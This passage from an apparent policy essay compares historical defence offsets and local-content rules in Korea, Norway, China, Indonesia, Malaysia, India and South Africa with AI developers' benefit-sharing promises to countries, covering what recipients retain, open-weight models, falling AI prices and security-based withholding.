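A government has to weigh these costs against the risk of losing access to foreign AI, which could be very expensive once hospitals and tax offices depend on it. Suppose Japan expected a cutoff to cost $150 billion, an invented figure. Spending $15 billion a year to prevent it would make sense only if the chance of a cutoff were at least 10 percent each year. If the risk were smaller, it would be cheaper to keep tested open-source models on domestic computers for essential services and buy the rest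 from abroad. Oxford Economics favours a similar mix, with strict controls for the most sensitive uses and access to global providers for the others, and points to Singapore as an example.

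## When suppliers did transfer capability

A country that pays extra for offsets or local content can still gain overall if its engineers learn new skills. South Korea learned to design a fighter jet, Norway built an offshore engineering industry, and Chinese factories learned to make better cars and much faster trains. Foreign companies that wanted an order, a licence or access to a market helped teach them. It is harder to say how much of the learning came from these deals, because the countries were also spending heavily on their own industries.

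### South Korea's fighter jets

South Korea began with a small American military helicopter, the 500MD, which Korean Air received a licence to make in the 1970s. In 1980 the Korean and American governments agreed that Korea could build the F-5, a light fighter. Samsung made the F-5's engines under licence from General Electric. According to *Restructuring of Korea's Defense Aerospace Industry* (Cho 2003), Samsung moved production of 78 engine parts, worth 42 percent of the engine's value, to Korea over three years.

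The government then wanted 120 advanced fighters, most of them built in Korea. In 1989 it chose McDonnell Douglas's F/A-18. When the price rose from $5 billion to $6.2 billion within a year, it switched to the F-16, made by General Dynamics, whose fighter business Lockheed later bought. The first 12 F-16s arrived complete, Korean workers assembled the next 36 from kits, and Samsung manufactured the remaining 72 under licence. A later order for 20 more brought the total to 140 by August 2004, according to The Korea Times' *Lockheed Martin's joint projects with Korea* (2011).

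American officials had doubts about this plan. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified in 1990 that Korean companies had limited experience for the level of work they were taking on. The GAO's *U.S.-Korea Fighter Coproduction Program* also noted that the Pentagon had given Korea a list of items that it had to buy instead of make. Korean companies already expected their American partner to help them design later aircraft, according to *Arming Our Allies*, a US government report from the same year.

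The F-16 offset eventually provided that help. At first the Korean government mainly asked for orders for aircraft parts, to earn export income, but it gradually gave priority to technology. Lockheed trained Samsung's engineers and helped them develop a supersonic trainer, the T-50, which gave them a project to practise on. Cho puts the development cost at $1.2 billion, almost double the original estimate. The Korean government paid 70 percent of that, about $840 million, while Samsung paid 17 percent and Lockheed 13 percent. Korea would probably not have got the T-50 if it had budgeted only for the F-16s and expected the offset to cover the rest.

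Lockheed's 13 percent share gave it a reason to teach well, because it would profit if the aircraft sold. It hoped the US Air Force would buy at least 350. The Korea Times (2013) reported that Lockheed was still promising to push for that sale while trying to persuade Korea to buy its F-35 fighter. In 2018, the Air Force chose a trainer from Boeing and Saab instead.

Lockheed kept the most sensitive work. Paul Lewis of FlightGlobal reported during development that Lockheed engineers in Texas were designing the wing. The fire-control system and the fly-by-wire system, in which computers turn the pilot's movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, would also stay in the United States. Lockheed was to release the source code later, on a schedule that had not been agreed. The T-50 first flew in August 2002. A year later, Cho still rated Korea's know-how as low in testing and in system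 integration, which means making all of an aircraft's parts work together. An inspector in 2003 could have marked the transfer as complete because the aircraft flew, although Korea could not have designed it alone.

Korea's next fighter, the KF-21, was a better test. Lockheed promised technology for it as an offset when Korea bought 40 F-35s, and Grevatt (2019), in *ADEX 2019*, reported that the company was delivering. But Lockheed needed the American government's approval to transfer some of what it had promised. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KF-X Moves Forward* reported that the government had yet to decide whether to approve all of the transfer, and in 2015 the government refused four technologies, including the radar. Korean engineers developed a radar themselves, with some Israeli help, and the KF-21 first flew in July 2022. The plane still has an American engine, so Korea needs Washington's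 permission to export it.

The programme also cost more than its development budget. Cho says the government ordered the last 20 F-16s to keep the production line busy until the T-50 was ready, not because the air force needed them. Three Korean conglomerates had been losing money on competing aircraft businesses, and in 1999 the government made them merge those businesses into Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI). Around 2003 the industry expected to sell about 800 T-50s and light fighters based on the T-50. Shephard Media's *Is South Korea now a one-stop shop for military aircraft exports?* describes the T-50 family as KAI's main export success, but foreign orders were roughly 150 by 2025.

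Korea might have learned to design aircraft without offsets, though more slowly. It became a leading maker of ships and cars in the same decades without arms deals. *An Analysis of Second-Tier Arms Producing Countries Offset Policies* (Confer, 2008), a thesis for the US Air Force's graduate school, concluded that offsets had not substantially improved the technology of the buyers' defence industries. Confer found that countries seeking self-sufficiency rarely succeeded, while those that became specialised suppliers to the world market did better. But his Korean data end in 2006, five years before the T-50 won its first export order, so they leave out most of what came of the F-16 offset.

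Korea's later offsets have been less impressive. Airbus sold it four tanker aircraft and promised technology, exports by small Korean firms and military support. Yang, in *Offset Trade Benefits Decreased During Weapon Procurement*, reported how much Airbus had delivered as its 2024 deadline approached:

| Promise | Value | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | $84.3 million | 92.6 percent |
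| Exports by small firms | $536.3 million | 10 percent |
| Military support | $6.3 million | 1 percent |

Airbus had delivered about 21 percent of these promises by value. In India, suppliers bought parts and avoided technology transfer, whereas Airbus did the opposite in Korea. This may be because Airbus could complete a list of technical items by itself but needed buyers to export small firms' products.

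### Norway's oil suppliers

When Norway found oil in 1969 it had no oil industry, but it did have shipyards, a large merchant fleet and engineers who had built hydroelectric dams. A 1972 rule told oil companies to use Norwegian goods and services if these were competitive in price, quality, delivery time and service. Companies showed a government office their lists of invited bidders, and the office could ask them to add Norwegian firms. This gave Norwegian firms a chance to bid, but they still had to compete for the contracts. Brazil later set fixed local content percentages, which obliged oil companies to buy locally even when local yards were late or expensive.

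Norway's state oil company, Statoil, learned by working beside an experienced operator for a limited time. The American company Mobil developed Statfjord, one of the largest fields in the North Sea, while Statoil held half of the licence. Statoil took over as operator in 1987.

From the late 1970s the government also asked foreign companies to carry out research in Norway, and it considered their record when awarding new licences. Companies could deduct research costs from profits that Norway taxed at more than 80 percent, so the state in effect paid most of the bill. In the supplier's decision rule, the cost of delivery (k) was small and the future business at risk (r) was very large. Because Norway held regular licensing rounds, a company that neglected its promises could expect this to hurt its chances of winning a licence a few years later.

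One result was a better way to move oil and gas. A well produces a mixture of oil, gas and water, and slugs of liquid can block a long pipeline. If engineers can predict the flow, they can send the mixture straight to land without building an expensive platform to separate it at sea. Oil companies helped pay for Norwegian research on the problem, including experiments at a large laboratory near Trondheim. Norwegian researchers used the results to improve OLGA, a program that simulates the flow, and oil companies around the world adopted it. Since 2007 the Snøhvit gas field has sent its unprocessed output through a 143-kilometre pipeline to the Norwegian coast.

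Norway gave up its formal preference for local suppliers when it joined the European single market in 1994. By the early 2010s, its suppliers were earning well over 100 billion kroner a year abroad from underwater equipment, drilling technology and engineering services. Foreign customers had no duty to buy from Norwegian companies, so these sales are good evidence of capability. They are weaker evidence that the policy worked, because Norway already had oil, shipyards and engineers and might have developed the same capability without preferences or research agreements.

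### Joint ventures in Chinese cars

China offers better evidence on cause and effect, because some of its carmakers had foreign partners and others did not. For about four decades, foreign companies had to form a joint venture with a Chinese manufacturer to make cars in China. Chinese partners learned very little from the early ventures. Foreign companies used them to avoid import tariffs of around 250 percent, and shipped in kits of parts for Chinese workers to assemble. In 1994 the government banned these kits, required local parts and research centres, and capped foreign ownership at 50 percent. It lifted the cap in 2022.

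Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, asked whether the Chinese partners learned from these ventures when they designed cars under their own brands. The obvious method would be to compare Chinese carmakers with and without a foreign partner. But the government chose the partners, all of them state-owned, so a difference in quality might reflect the choice and not the partnership. The raw figures, which show defects per 100 vehicles in the first months of ownership, illustrate the difficulty:

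| Maker | 2001 to 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese makers with a foreign partner | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese makers without one | 348 | 133 |

Carmakers with a partner improved more, but they started with much worse cars. Carmakers without a partner cut defects by more than 60 percent.

Bai and colleagues therefore looked at what each car was relatively good at. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese company Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW makes cars that use little fuel. If the partners learned from these ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have unusually good engines for their overall quality, and FAW's should be unusually economical. The researchers used owner surveys from 2001 to 2014 covering 19 aspects of quality. For each model they removed its overall quality and the average for its class of car, which left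 only its relative strengths and weaknesses. They then compared nearly 14,000 pairs, each with one joint-venture model and one Chinese model.

Chinese carmakers' own models tended to share the strengths of their joint ventures' models. When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own car in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher than other Chinese makers' cars, so about a tenth of the foreign strength passed to the partner.

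Bai and colleagues converted this into defects by comparing the partners' cars, which had 498 defects per 100 vehicles in 2001, with joint-venture cars, which averaged 179 over the whole period. The gap was 319, and 0.098 of that is 31 defects. By 2014 the partners' cars had 375 fewer defects per 100 vehicles, so the partnership accounted for 8.3 percent of the improvement. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2025 with the same estimate.

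The researchers argue that the resemblance did not arise because foreign companies picked partners with strengths like their own, since most Chinese partners had hardly made a passenger car before the ventures of the 1980s and 1990s and had no such strengths. The effect appears only for ventures formed before 2000 and is strongest in those more than ten years old. The researchers also found that buyers seldom considered a venture's car and its partner's car as alternatives, so the resemblance probably did not come from designing for the same customers.

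Workers who changed jobs seem to have carried much of the knowledge. Those who left a joint venture for a Chinese maker joined that venture's Chinese partner 27 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent if they had moved at random. The researchers attribute about a third of the effect to these moves and 14 percent to shared parts suppliers, although their data on both are incomplete and do not prove cause. Only 27 of the 10,626 patent sales and licences involving car companies came from a joint venture, so an official who counted those deals would have seen almost no transfer.

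The 8.3 percent measures the additional gain from being a partner. It leaves out whatever all Chinese carmakers learned from having foreign companies in the country, and it cannot show what would have happened if China had let foreigners own their factories outright. *On the Estimation of Cross-Firm Productivity Spillovers with an Application to FDI* (2023) finds that Chinese makers of electrical machinery learned from foreign investment more generally between 1998 and 2007. For the typical firm, a 1 percent rise in its peers' productivity raised its own by about 0.33 percent, and the effect was positive for about 84 percent of firms. If knowledge spreads this readily among carmakers too, some of what China gained by requiring joint ventures would have reached it anyway. The study of car quality classed BYD, which became China's best-selling car brand in 2023, as having no foreign partner.

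### China's high-speed trains

China's railway ministry had a stronger position than the car regulators because it was the only customer. In 2004 it invited bids for 140 trains that could run at 200 kilometres an hour. Foreign manufacturers could take part only if they had a Chinese partner and transferred technology to it. Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada won the orders. Siemens of Germany lost because it asked for too much money, but it made a better offer in 2005 and won an order for 60 faster trains.

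Kawasaki's order followed much the same steps as Korea's F-16 order. Kawasaki supplied three complete trains and six in kits, and its partner Sifang, in Qingdao, built the other 51. Sifang produced a faster train in 2010, and in 2017 China introduced the Fuxing trains, which Chinese companies designed to Chinese standards. Sifang also built the trains for Indonesia's first high-speed line, which opened in 2023. Kawasaki came to regard its former customer as a competitor and objected in 2011 when Chinese companies sought foreign patents on designs it considered its own.

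The economists Yatang Lin, Yu Qin and Zhuan Xie compared Chinese cities whose factories received the foreign technology with other Chinese cities, before and after 2004. They found that patents related to high-speed rail grew significantly faster in the receiving cities. The comparison removes influences that affected all cities equally, such as the national growth in patenting. It cannot fully remove selection bias, because the ministry sent the technology to the strongest train makers, which were also the most likely to improve without it. A Chinese-designed train had already reached 321 kilometres an hour in a test in 2002. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since a company can file many without making a better train.

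### Indonesia's aircraft company

Indonesia bought F-16s from General Dynamics in 1986 and asked for work in return, as Korea did a few years later when it chose the same aircraft to build at home.

| | South Korea | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| F-16s in the programme | 140 | 12 |
| Local work | Building most of the aircraft | 200 sets of wing flaps, tail skins and doors |
| Next project | The T-50, at the same plant | None |

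The Indonesian work took 800,000 hours, and staff at the state aircraft company, IPTN, learned to make parts from advanced composite materials. But no further orders came, and the company abandoned the tools.

IPTN started in 1976 with about 500 workers and 17 engineers, and by the early 1990s it employed some 16,000 people. It first assembled a small Spanish transport aircraft under licence, then designed a larger one, the CN-235, jointly with the Spanish company CASA, and finally developed its own airliner, the N-250. Korea followed the same progression.

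The Asian financial crisis of 1997 ended Indonesia's N-250 airliner programme. As a condition of its loans, the International Monetary Fund required Indonesia to stop subsidising the manufacturer, IPTN, and the plane never went into production. IPTN, which became PT Dirgantara Indonesia in 2000, cut its staff from 9,670 to 3,720 in 2004. Many of the engineers Indonesia had paid to train went to work for Boeing and Airbus.

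By then Korea was selling aircraft to Indonesia and offering offsets of its own. Indonesia bought 20 Korean training aircraft between 2001 and 2008 and assembled some locally. The work was worth $2.1 million, less than 5 percent of the price, and the Indonesian company hired fewer than ten people for it. KAI lent a special tool for fitting the propellers and took it back when the work ended.

After the collapse, Indonesia still had a capable supplier of aircraft parts, though not the aircraft industry that the government had hoped would transform the rest of the economy. The company won contracts in open competition to make parts for the Airbus A380, and its earlier offset work had helped it earn the certificates it needed to bid. From 2012, a new partnership with Airbus on the CN-295, a longer version of the CN-235, brought training, tools and assembly work.

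### Offsets and dependence in Malaysia and India

Spindel (2024), in *Defense offsets and political leverage*, reports that Malaysia had offset obligations of $6.72 billion on contracts worth $10.34 billion between 2010 and 2020. The money has gone to aerospace, green technology, health care, cybersecurity and doctoral places in Britain. She cites earlier research that found nearly 40 percent of the companies that benefited from Malaysian offsets still relied on foreign technology, components and machinery. Most projects consisted of simple metalwork or making parts exactly to a foreign design.

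Spindel's explanation is that when a country makes a part the foreign manufacturer needs, each side depends on the other. This can give the country considerable power. When Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018, Britain could not complete its own sales of Eurofighter jets without German parts. Under an indirect offset, the buyer relies on the seller for both the weapon and something else, such as a training course. She argues that this keeps countries like Malaysia on the edge of the arms trade.

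Her Indian case shows that direct offsets can fail too. India has favoured defence work and offered extra credit for technology, but foreign companies doubted the quality of its manufacturing. Ecuador cancelled an order for Indian helicopters in 2015 after four of its seven crashed. Lockheed discussed building whole F-16s in India, but the eventual agreement was only for an Indian company, Tata, to make 29 sets of fighter wings. Spindel concludes that only countries with advanced factories can use direct offsets to gain influence.

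Offsets can still build capability when they bring no political leverage. A Malaysian cybersecurity degree paid for by BAE may produce graduates who can protect a hospital's computers, even if it gives Malaysia no power over Britain. Malaysian companies also learned to maintain the weapons the country had bought, and some began exporting civil aerospace parts and electronics. The offsets did much less for joint production or research, which the government had also wanted. Spindel's evidence is strong that Malaysia is dependent in the arms trade, but it does not establish that indirect offsets transfer no skills.

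### Jobs in South Africa's defence industry

South Africa's 1999 arms deal included two sets of offsets. The trade department ran the civilian ones, which included the swimming pool and the tea estates, and Armscor, the state arms-buying agency, ran the defence ones. Van Dyk, Haines and Wood (2016) argue in *Development in Adversity* that the defence offsets stopped the decline of an industry that had been shrinking since the late 1980s. They credit the programme with preserving 59,002 jobs.

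That figure is in person-years, so one job that lasts ten years counts as ten. Spread over the 13 years from 2000 to 2012, it averages about 4,500 jobs at a time. Only 7,970 person-years, or about 600 jobs at a time, were in the companies that did the work. The authors' economic model assigns the rest to suppliers and to shops where workers spent their wages.

The model also counts all 14.2 billion rand of offset value as new activity. Some of it was probably work the companies would have had anyway, and some was the credited value of technology, which is not spending. Van Dyk and colleagues write that the programme tripled gross national product, but their own table shows that it added 18.2 billion rand, around half of 1 percent of one year's output. Van Dyk had worked at Armscor and then at Denel, which benefited from the offsets. This gave him access to records that outsiders could not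 see, and a stake in how people judged the offsets.

His examples are more persuasive than the model. A South African company made helmet-tracking systems for the country's Gripen jets and then won a 200 million rand order for the Eurofighter. Saab's South African subsidiary employed 1,064 people and earned 60 percent of its revenue from exports in 2011. About 100 Denel staff trained in Sweden, and Denel then won a contract to make parts for the Airbus A400M transport aircraft.

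Denel also shows that a company can gain skills and still fail. Its aircraft-parts division never became profitable under Saab's guidance, and in 2019 Denel was trying to get out of the A400M contract because the work was losing money. By 2021 the group could not pay salaries in full, and many engineers left.

Van Dyk and colleagues also count as a success Finland's purchase of the Umkhonto air-defence missile, which Denel had supplied for South Africa's new corvettes. But they note that the government had required local work on the corvettes' combat systems in the tender itself, not through the offset programme, so the sale owes less to offsets than it appears to. South Africa could already design advanced weapons, having done so under arms embargoes in the 1970s and 1980s. A country in that position may preserve more skill by ordering from its own engineers than by asking a foreign supplier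 to find them work.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Absorptive capacity, the skills a country already has, is the usual explanation for successful transfer, but it is incomplete. It fits Norway's shipyards and China's train factories well. However, China made only 2,600 passenger cars in 1978, and its carmakers still learned over the following decades. India had far more engineers when it began its offset programme, yet its auditors found no case of high technology reaching Indian industry. Existing skills make learning faster, but a country can build them along the way if it keeps its engineers in work, whereas Indonesia's aircraft company lost its engineers within a few years.

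A long series of orders keeps engineers in work, which probably explains much of the difference between Korea and Indonesia, but it is not enough by itself. India's state aircraft maker, HAL, built more than 200 Russian Su-30 fighters under licence, many more than Korea's F-16s, without learning to design a comparable aircraft, because building to someone else's drawings teaches manufacturing rather than design. Korea followed its F-16s with an aircraft that its own engineers had to help design, and it paid most of the cost.

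The T-50 and the pipeline research were also precise goals. An official can check whether a supersonic trainer flies, but not whether a supplier has transferred "high technology". India's request for help with its Kaveri engine was just as precise but was stuck in talks for years. Chinese carmakers learned without a list of technologies because their staff worked beside foreign engineers for years. A precise goal is most useful when the two sides won't work together every day.

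Competition between suppliers helped Korea and China obtain technology. Flamm (1999), in *The Policy Context for Military Aerospace Offsets*, explains why American arms companies agreed so easily to share it. Taxpayers had funded most of their technology, so a company could profit by licensing it for a fraction of what it had cost to develop. Foreign governments could also play several American companies off against each other, and the US government could not favour one over another. But competition leads suppliers to promise more without ensuring that they deliver. South Africa's bidders made enormous promises in 1999, and the trade department later excused them from most of the investment they had promised. Lockheed beat two rivals to sell Korea the F-35 partly by offering technology that the US government then withheld.

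A buyer with little bargaining power can still learn something. Indonesia paid for four Korean landing ships with Korean export credit, so it was poorly placed to ask for technology. The shipyard that built two of them in Indonesia received manuals in Korean, which nobody there could read. Its engineers had to redraw parts of the design, and the yard later won a $90 million order from the Philippines over Korean competitors.

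Selling abroad forced Norwegian suppliers and the Indonesian parts maker to meet standards that their own governments could not relax. China's train makers improved with few exports, but they, like carmakers in China, had a home market that no other country could offer. Most of Beijing's roughly 80,000 taxis between 2004 and 2015 came from a single joint venture, according to *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), but 48 firms in China were each making more than 10,000 cars a year by 2014. Strong competition at home can partly replace exports, but a small country cannot count on having it, so export customers matter more there.

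An end date should push local firms to improve before their protection runs out. Norway's preferences ended in 1994, and Spindel reports that Britain dropped its formal offset policy in 2012 because foreign arms companies already had work there that would be expensive to move. Korea succeeded without an end date. It earned nearly $800 million from offsets between 2016 and 2020, about a tenth of the previous five years' total, but it still uses them. Invest Korea's *New Opportunities in the Korean Defense Market and Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes reforms meant to build closer technology partnerships between foreign and Korean firms. Indonesia's subsidies ended suddenly during a financial crisis, and the industry collapsed. Companies that know the end date years in advance have time to find other customers.

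These comparisons cannot prove which conditions cause success, because of selection bias. Suppliers offer better technology to countries that can already use it, governments give the work to their strongest companies, and writers choose the T-50 as an example because the project produced an aircraft that flew. The car study addresses part of this bias, but only in estimating the extra gain from having a foreign partner.

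When more local firms qualify for an offset programme than it can take, a government could produce better evidence if it chose among them by lottery. Five years later, it could compare the firms it chose with those it did not, on what they can make and whether foreign customers buy it. Defence ministries are unlikely to choose missile makers this way, but they could use a lottery to allocate training places and select small suppliers.

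## How far the comparison with AI holds

The lessons of the arms trade and the oil industry fit some AI promises much better than others. South Korea kept its F-16s, and the skills its engineers had gained, after Lockheed's staff went home. But much of what AI developers offer countries is the use of a model on somebody else's computers, and a country keeps little once the service stops. Other AI promises, such as training courses or a data centre, are closer to ordinary offsets.

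### What a country keeps

A developer can end access to a hosted model in seconds. A fighter jet also depends on its maker, for parts and software, but losing that support takes years to have its full effect. Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s. American support ended after the 1979 revolution, yet Iran kept some flying for more than forty years with smuggled, salvaged and home-made parts.

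| What the country received | What it has if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft | The aircraft, until parts run out |
| A factory and trained engineers | Both, if other customers place orders |
| Use of a hosted AI model | Its own data and software, but no model |
| An open-weight model on its own computers | The model, without newer versions |
| Money | Whatever it has bought |

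Price rises and restrictions are harder to spot than a withdrawal. Suppose a developer promises a country free use of its chatbot and later lowers the daily limit or moves free users to a weaker model. The number of registered users stays the same, so an official who counts users would record the promise as kept.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare AI with the oil industry in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* and cite recent cases of companies cutting off access. In 2025 Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's use of some cloud services, after reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Scale AI, which pays people to label data for training models, shut whole countries out of its work platform overnight without explanation. Many people will approve of Microsoft's decision, but a company could cut off a tax office in the same way.

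The American government has not offered to limit its own power to interrupt service. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) examines the White House science office's statements on helping other countries build "sovereign AI" with American technology. The offer lets a country decide how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, while the chips, the leading models and much of the cloud software stay under American control. It does not guarantee uninterrupted access or the right to keep a system running if American policy changes. European officials call the risk of being cut off a technology "kill switch".

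Governments are hedging by backing sovereign AI projects. Chavez counted roughly 40 such projects in about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. Some of that growth may come from governments attaching a fashionable label to projects they would have funded anyway.

### Using a model and being able to make one

A pilot can fly an F-16 without knowing how to build one. Similarly, a teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot has gained a useful tool, but her country has not gained the ability to supply it. A country can acquire several distinct abilities between using a chatbot and supplying one. Its programmers might build a clinic's appointment system on top of a foreign model, adapt a model with local medical records, or run one on a computer in the capital. Training a model from scratch is much harder and more expensive than any of these.

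An access commitment usually covers using a model and building software on top of it, neither of which necessarily transfers capability. A ministry can test for this transfer by asking its staff to move one service to another company's model. If they can do it in a few weeks, they have learned a skill of their own, but if they need the original developer's help, the ministry has only bought a service.

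Access can be valuable without any transfer, just as a country can benefit from antibiotics it does not manufacture. But it is a mistake to record access as transfer, for example by reporting a million chatbot accounts as a rise in national AI capability. An arms buyer is less likely to confuse the two, because receiving a jet is obviously different from gaining the ability to design one.

### Open-weight models

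Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model. A company can stop releasing new versions but cannot take back the copies people already have. An open-weight model is therefore the closest AI equivalent of a delivered aircraft. Unlike an aircraft, it needs no spare parts from its maker, though its owner does need computers to run it.

The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A ministry that lost its hosted service could fall back on a model about as good as the best one of the previous year. That would be enough to summarise letters or translate leaflets, if the ministry had prepared the computers and tested the replacement in advance.

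Downloading a model does not give a country the means to make the next one. As Dennis and colleagues point out, developers rarely publish everything another team would need to repeat the training, and they usually keep the best training data private. The recipient can adapt the model, but in a few years it will need a newer one from somebody else.

Many countries would also struggle to use what they can legally download. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that the necessary data, computing power and expertise are concentrated elsewhere. He adds that no AI system has yet been formally recognized as a digital public good, a status that an international alliance grants to open software, data and content that serve development goals. The lack of recognition is weak evidence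 about how useful open models are, because the alliance is still adapting its standard to AI.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a developer that promises to give them to a particular country promises nothing additional. Computers, electricity, engineers or help adapting the model to local languages would be additional. These resemble the older offsets, and officials can check them in similar ways.

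### What falling prices do to a promise

A welding course costs about the same next year as this year, but the price of AI is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

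At that rate, access worth $100 million today will cost about $7.7 million to provide in a year. How this affects a promise depends on which terms the promise fixes. Suppose a developer offers a country $100 million worth of model use a year for five years. The table is based on three assumptions: prices match the developer's costs, the price of a given capability falls to one-thirteenth of its previous level each year, and the newest model always costs the same.

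| What the promise fixes | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Cost over five years | What the country gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum of money, spent at current prices | $100m | $100m | $500m | 13 times more use of the same capability each year |
| An amount of use at today's capability | $100m | $7.7m | $108m | The same service throughout |
| The same amount of use of the newest model | $100m | $100m | $500m | A service that keeps improving |

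A developer can therefore announce a $500 million promise that costs it $108 million, 92 percent of it in the first year. If a government credited the full $500 million, the credit ratio would be 4.6 without any multiplier. A promise stated in dollars has the same weakness if the developer converts the dollars into use at the prices in effect when it signed.

The exact rate of price decline has a limited effect on the total cost. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If they fell only 4.7-fold a year throughout, today's capability would cost $127 million over the five years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, which would raise the cost to $144 million, still less than a third of the announced sum.

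Delay also becomes very profitable with AI. India lets arms suppliers move part of an obligation to a later year, which saves them little if the work costs the same then. A developer that owed $100 million of use at today's capability would save about $92 million by getting a one-year extension.

The newest models do not get cheaper in the same way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than the model before it, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a price 20 percent lower than Fable 5.1's, charging $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of input and $40 per million of output (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If Fable 5.2 uses as many tokens per task as Fable 5.1, a task now costs about the same as it did on the model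 before Fable 5.1.

A promise of access to whichever model is newest is therefore worth far more than a promise of access to today's, but a country may not need the newest model. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models offer 90 percent of the leading models' capability at a sixth of the cost. For routine office work, a ministry would do better to get six times as much use of a cheaper model for the same money. It should be wary of quotas in tokens, though, because if its use grew 25-fold, a quota that had once met all its needs would meet 4 percent of them.

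These prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of a public service. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which resembles handling a pension claim. People also still have to check the results. If a translated document costs $1 for the model and $9 for a human reviewer, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total only from $10 to $9.08. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that developers may be charging less than cost to win users, in which case prices could stop falling when investors want a profit.

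### Whether markets would spread AI anyway

Falling prices strengthen the objection that benefit-sharing promises are redundant. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and no treaty or offset had required it. Chavez makes a similar point about India, where American cloud companies already sell AI services and are building data centres. He expects a government programme to promote American AI there would add little and might slow down deals companies would have made anyway.

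The objection is much weaker for people who cannot pay. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a $20 monthly subscription took at least 20 percent of the average income in low-income countries. Early in 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $18, or about 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. The same use of Fable 5.2 costs $48, which would be 24 percent in India and 45 percent in Ethiopia at those incomes. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should now cost well under a dollar for the same use. The market has made older capability affordable to many more people, but most of them still cannot afford the newest.

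Cheaper models don't help the two billion people who, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026), lack internet access. Language is a further barrier. Yew and colleagues cite reports that SEA-LION, a model built in Singapore with government backing, outperformed leading companies' models on Indonesian languages. Those companies had left a gap even in a country as large as Indonesia, but a neighbouring government filled it without a promise from any foreign developer. The large companies may have caught up since.

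Another reply to the objection is that timing matters. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. After a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, forceps became part of standard medical practice within a decade, first in Europe and then more widely. Many mothers and babies died in the meantime. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and it spread quickly. A promise that brings a useful medical tool forward by five years has additionality, even if the market would eventually have delivered the tool anyway.

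Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that the opportunity to benefit is not enough. On that view, a chatbot has not yet met the claim of people who lack electricity, a phone or a language it supports. They also accept that most everyday uses of AI are not yet necessary for securing human rights, so a poor country could reasonably prefer money for clinics.

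The redundancy objection is therefore strongest for a deal like Malta's, which gives citizens of a wealthy, well-connected country a paid chatbot. It is weaker for Rwanda, where Anthropic's agreement includes training and credits. Internet connections, devices and local-language data would probably add more than training or credits, but developers' deals with countries mostly concern models and training.

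### Security as a reason and as an excuse

Developers and governments sometimes have good reasons to withhold what they promised. Dennis and colleagues warn that advanced models could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that more competition at the frontier could push developers to cut safety testing. Hosted access reduces the risk of misuse because the developer can monitor use and block dangerous requests, which it cannot do once someone has downloaded the weights. But this control also makes access less secure for the recipient.

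Export controls can also stop a supplier that wants to deliver. Lockheed offered South Korea fighter technology, but the American government refused to release it. Rules on AI can change faster. In January 2025 the United States published a rule restricting exports of the most advanced model weights, and in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule, days before most of it was due to take effect. A developer that promised weights to a foreign laboratory that winter could have lost its legal right to deliver them and regained it within months.

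A recipient can judge whether a security reason is genuine by looking at how the developer treats other customers. Danger is a plausible explanation if the developer withholds a model from everyone, but it cannot explain why a ministry never received its promised free access if the developer sells the same model at full price to private companies in the country. A security reason should also excuse only the dangerous part of the promise. For example, Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity work. A developer might sensibly refuse a cybersecurity model to a ministry it has not vetted, but that would not justify cancelling a course for teachers.

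Governments can also use security as a bargaining tool. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading AI state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Officials might record this as benefit sharing, although the recipient would have made concessions to get something it would have had anyway. The same state could wait until another country's hospitals relied on its models and then threaten to cut off access.

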